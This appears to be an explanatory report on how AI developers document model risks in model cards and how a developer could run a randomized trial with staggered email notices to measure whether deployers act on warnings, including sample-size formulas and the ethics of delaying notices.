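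Many developers reported only what was easy to measure. One team ran a well-known test for bias in images of faces because it took little work and allowed comparison with other models, but the team didn't test for made-up answers. Teams with specialist help did better. In one company, an ethics group tested the model and helped write the risk section, the only part of the card the developers hadn't written themselves.

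Several developers thought someone else should look for problems. One didn't report bias because the training data was public and others could examine it. Another's documentation told users to check the model's quality in their own product. This is sensible advice, but deployers who expect the developer to have found the serious faults may not follow it. Tang and colleagues recruited people who had already documented models, so developers who don't document their models may have different reasons for not reporting risks.

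### The missing evidence

No published study appears to have observed a deployer changing a decision about a real product because of a risk statement in a model card. The closest evidence comes from surveys of what people say they do and experiments with hypothetical decisions. Deployers may well respond to warnings without researchers knowing, since companies seldom announce why they rejected a model or added a filter. But nobody can yet estimate, even roughly, what share of deployers act on a typical warning.

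*Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide from the law firm Cooley, recommends that companies check an open-weight model's licence, its country of origin and the history of any modified weights. It also advises them to choose between running the model themselves and renting it, review its outputs, and plan for changes in the law or in the model's availability. The checklist doesn't include reading the risk section of the model card or watching for later notices from the developer. Cooley does warn that a company running its own copy may have no contractual protection if the model produces harmful output, which is a good reason to do both. A company that followed the checklist exactly could miss a revised warning, though one firm's advice can't show what most companies do.

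### Sending notices on different dates

A developer could measure the effect of a notice by sending it to randomly chosen groups of deployers on different dates. Suppose Marlow discovers that Tern-30B sometimes omits the notice period when it summarises a contract. The mistake could be expensive, but people can usually put it right. Marlow releases a corrected version and a filter that flags summaries with no notice period, then runs the trial in five steps:

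1. It adds the warning to the model card, where anyone can read it.
2. It lists the deployers it can contact and whose response it can observe.
3. It emails the notice to a randomly chosen half of them that day.
4. After four weeks, it counts how many deployers in each half have switched to the corrected version, added the filter or stopped summarising contracts.
5. It emails the other half.

The difference between the two halves is the effect of the email. A newspaper story about the fault would reach both halves equally, so it wouldn't distort the comparison the way news coverage can distort studies of drug warnings. Researchers used the same method when they emailed server owners about Heartbleed. The trial wouldn't measure the effect of editing the card, because everyone can see the edit from the first day.

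Marlow should choose its outcomes before the trial starts and avoid relying on a questionnaire. Careful deployers are more likely to answer one, and those who have just received a warning may feel obliged to say they acted on it.

| Outcome | How researchers could observe it | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Version change | Host's records, or the version named in a project's public code | A deployer may download the new version and keep using the old one |
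| Added filter | Host's settings, public code, or the same test contract sent to every product | A deployer may have written a different filter |
| Withdrawn use | Product no longer summarises contracts | A company may have dropped the feature for another reason |
| Needless switch | A product that never handles contracts stops using Tern-30B | A company may have wanted a cheaper model |

The last outcome measures over-warning. If the notice leads as many unaffected companies to abandon the model as it leads affected companies to protect themselves, Marlow should rewrite it.

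Public code is a promising place to run such a trial, because researchers can see changes to it without asking anyone. Ajibode and colleagues found 169,314 applications on GitHub that load models from Hugging Face, and public email addresses for 20,787 of the people who worked on them. Far fewer of these applications would use any one model, and many may be hobby projects that nobody maintains.

### How many deployers a trial needs

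Suppose 10% of deployers would act within four weeks without an email, because they see the card or find the fault themselves. Marlow wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (the power). The number of deployers needed in each group is then:

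*n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is 0.10, *p₂* is 0.15 and *p* is their average, 0.125. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The first term in the square brackets comes to about 0.917 and the second to about 0.393:

*n = (0.917 + 0.393)² / 0.05² ≈ 686*

Marlow therefore needs about 686 deployers in each group, or 1,372 in total, and would need far more to detect a smaller effect. If the notice works as well as hoped, about 103 deployers in the first group will have acted within four weeks, compared with 69 in the second.

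| Share that acts without an email | Share that acts after an email | Deployers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,751 |

Unopened emails make the measured effect smaller. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, nearly half of the invitations went unopened. If half of Marlow's deployers open the notice, and it raises the share of them who act from 10% to 15%, the share for the whole group will rise to only 12.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 2,500 deployers per group. Marlow can't solve the problem by counting only those who opened the email, because they are probably more careful than the rest and might have acted anyway.

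A questionnaire would require contacting even more deployers. At a response rate of 5%, Marlow would have to contact about 13,700 per group to get 686 answers. The total for both groups, about 27,400, is more than the number of addresses Ajibode and colleagues found for users of all Hugging Face models.

### Deployments that change together

The figure of 686 is valid only if each deployer decides independently. But one company may run Tern-30B in five products, and the same engineer may update all of them. If Marlow assigned the products to groups separately, that engineer would read a notice meant for only some of them. Marlow should therefore assign each company, with all its products, to a single group.

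Five products that change together provide less information than five unrelated ones, so the trial has to be larger:

*deployments needed per group = 686 × [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

In this formula, *m* is the number of deployments per company, and *r* ranges from 0, if a company's deployments are no more alike than those of different companies, to 1, if they always change together. With five deployments per company and an *r* of 0.5, Marlow needs 2,058 deployments per group, from about 412 companies. If *r* is 1, it needs 686 companies per group, however many deployments each one has.

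An inference host that adds a filter for 1,000 customers has made a single decision, and there are too few hosts for a trial that compares them. A host could instead run its own trial by emailing the warning to randomly chosen customers and letting each decide whether to switch on the filter.

### Private deployments

Marlow can include a company in the trial only if it knows the company has the model, so the result would apply to customers of hosts, people on a gated list and projects with public code. Private deployers might respond less because nobody is watching them, or more if they run the model privately because their work is sensitive. If Marlow applies the result to them, it should say that this is a guess.

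Some deployers may also stop sending requests to their host during the trial, either because they have stopped using the model or because they have moved to a private copy with the same fault. If 10% of those who receive the notice do so, that is about 69 deployers in a group of 686, twice the difference of 34 that the trial is designed to detect. Marlow should publish the result calculated first as if all of them had stopped using the model, and then as if none had.

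### The ethics of delaying a warning

Someone could be harmed while the second group waits for its email. Marlow reduces this risk by updating the card for everyone on the first day, but many deployers won't look at it.

The expected harm from delaying the email depends on how likely the hazard is to cause a serious accident. If the email would have persuaded another 34 deployers in the second group to act, their deployments go unprotected for four more weeks. Suppose each unprotected deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year. The delay then adds about a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident in the group. If the yearly chance were 1 in 20, the delay would add about a 1 in 8 chance and would be very hard to justify.

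A shorter delay would be safer, but it might end before slow deployers have had time to change anything, in which case the trial would underestimate the effect. An independent ethics committee should approve the length of the delay and be able to end the trial if evidence of harm appears. Consent is also a problem, because asking people whether they will accept a late warning about contracts would itself warn them. Marlow could instead ask people, when they register to download the model, whether they agree to receive non-urgent notices at slightly different times.

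Marlow shouldn't delay an urgent notice such as the one about children's medicine doses. It can still learn something by emailing all deployers at once and randomly assigning each to one of two versions, such as one with written instructions and one with a ready-made filter attached. The difference between two good notices is likely to be small, and detecting a difference between response rates of 15% and 18% would take about 2,400 deployers per group. Few developers have that many contacts for a single model, but a hub could combine the results of many notices.
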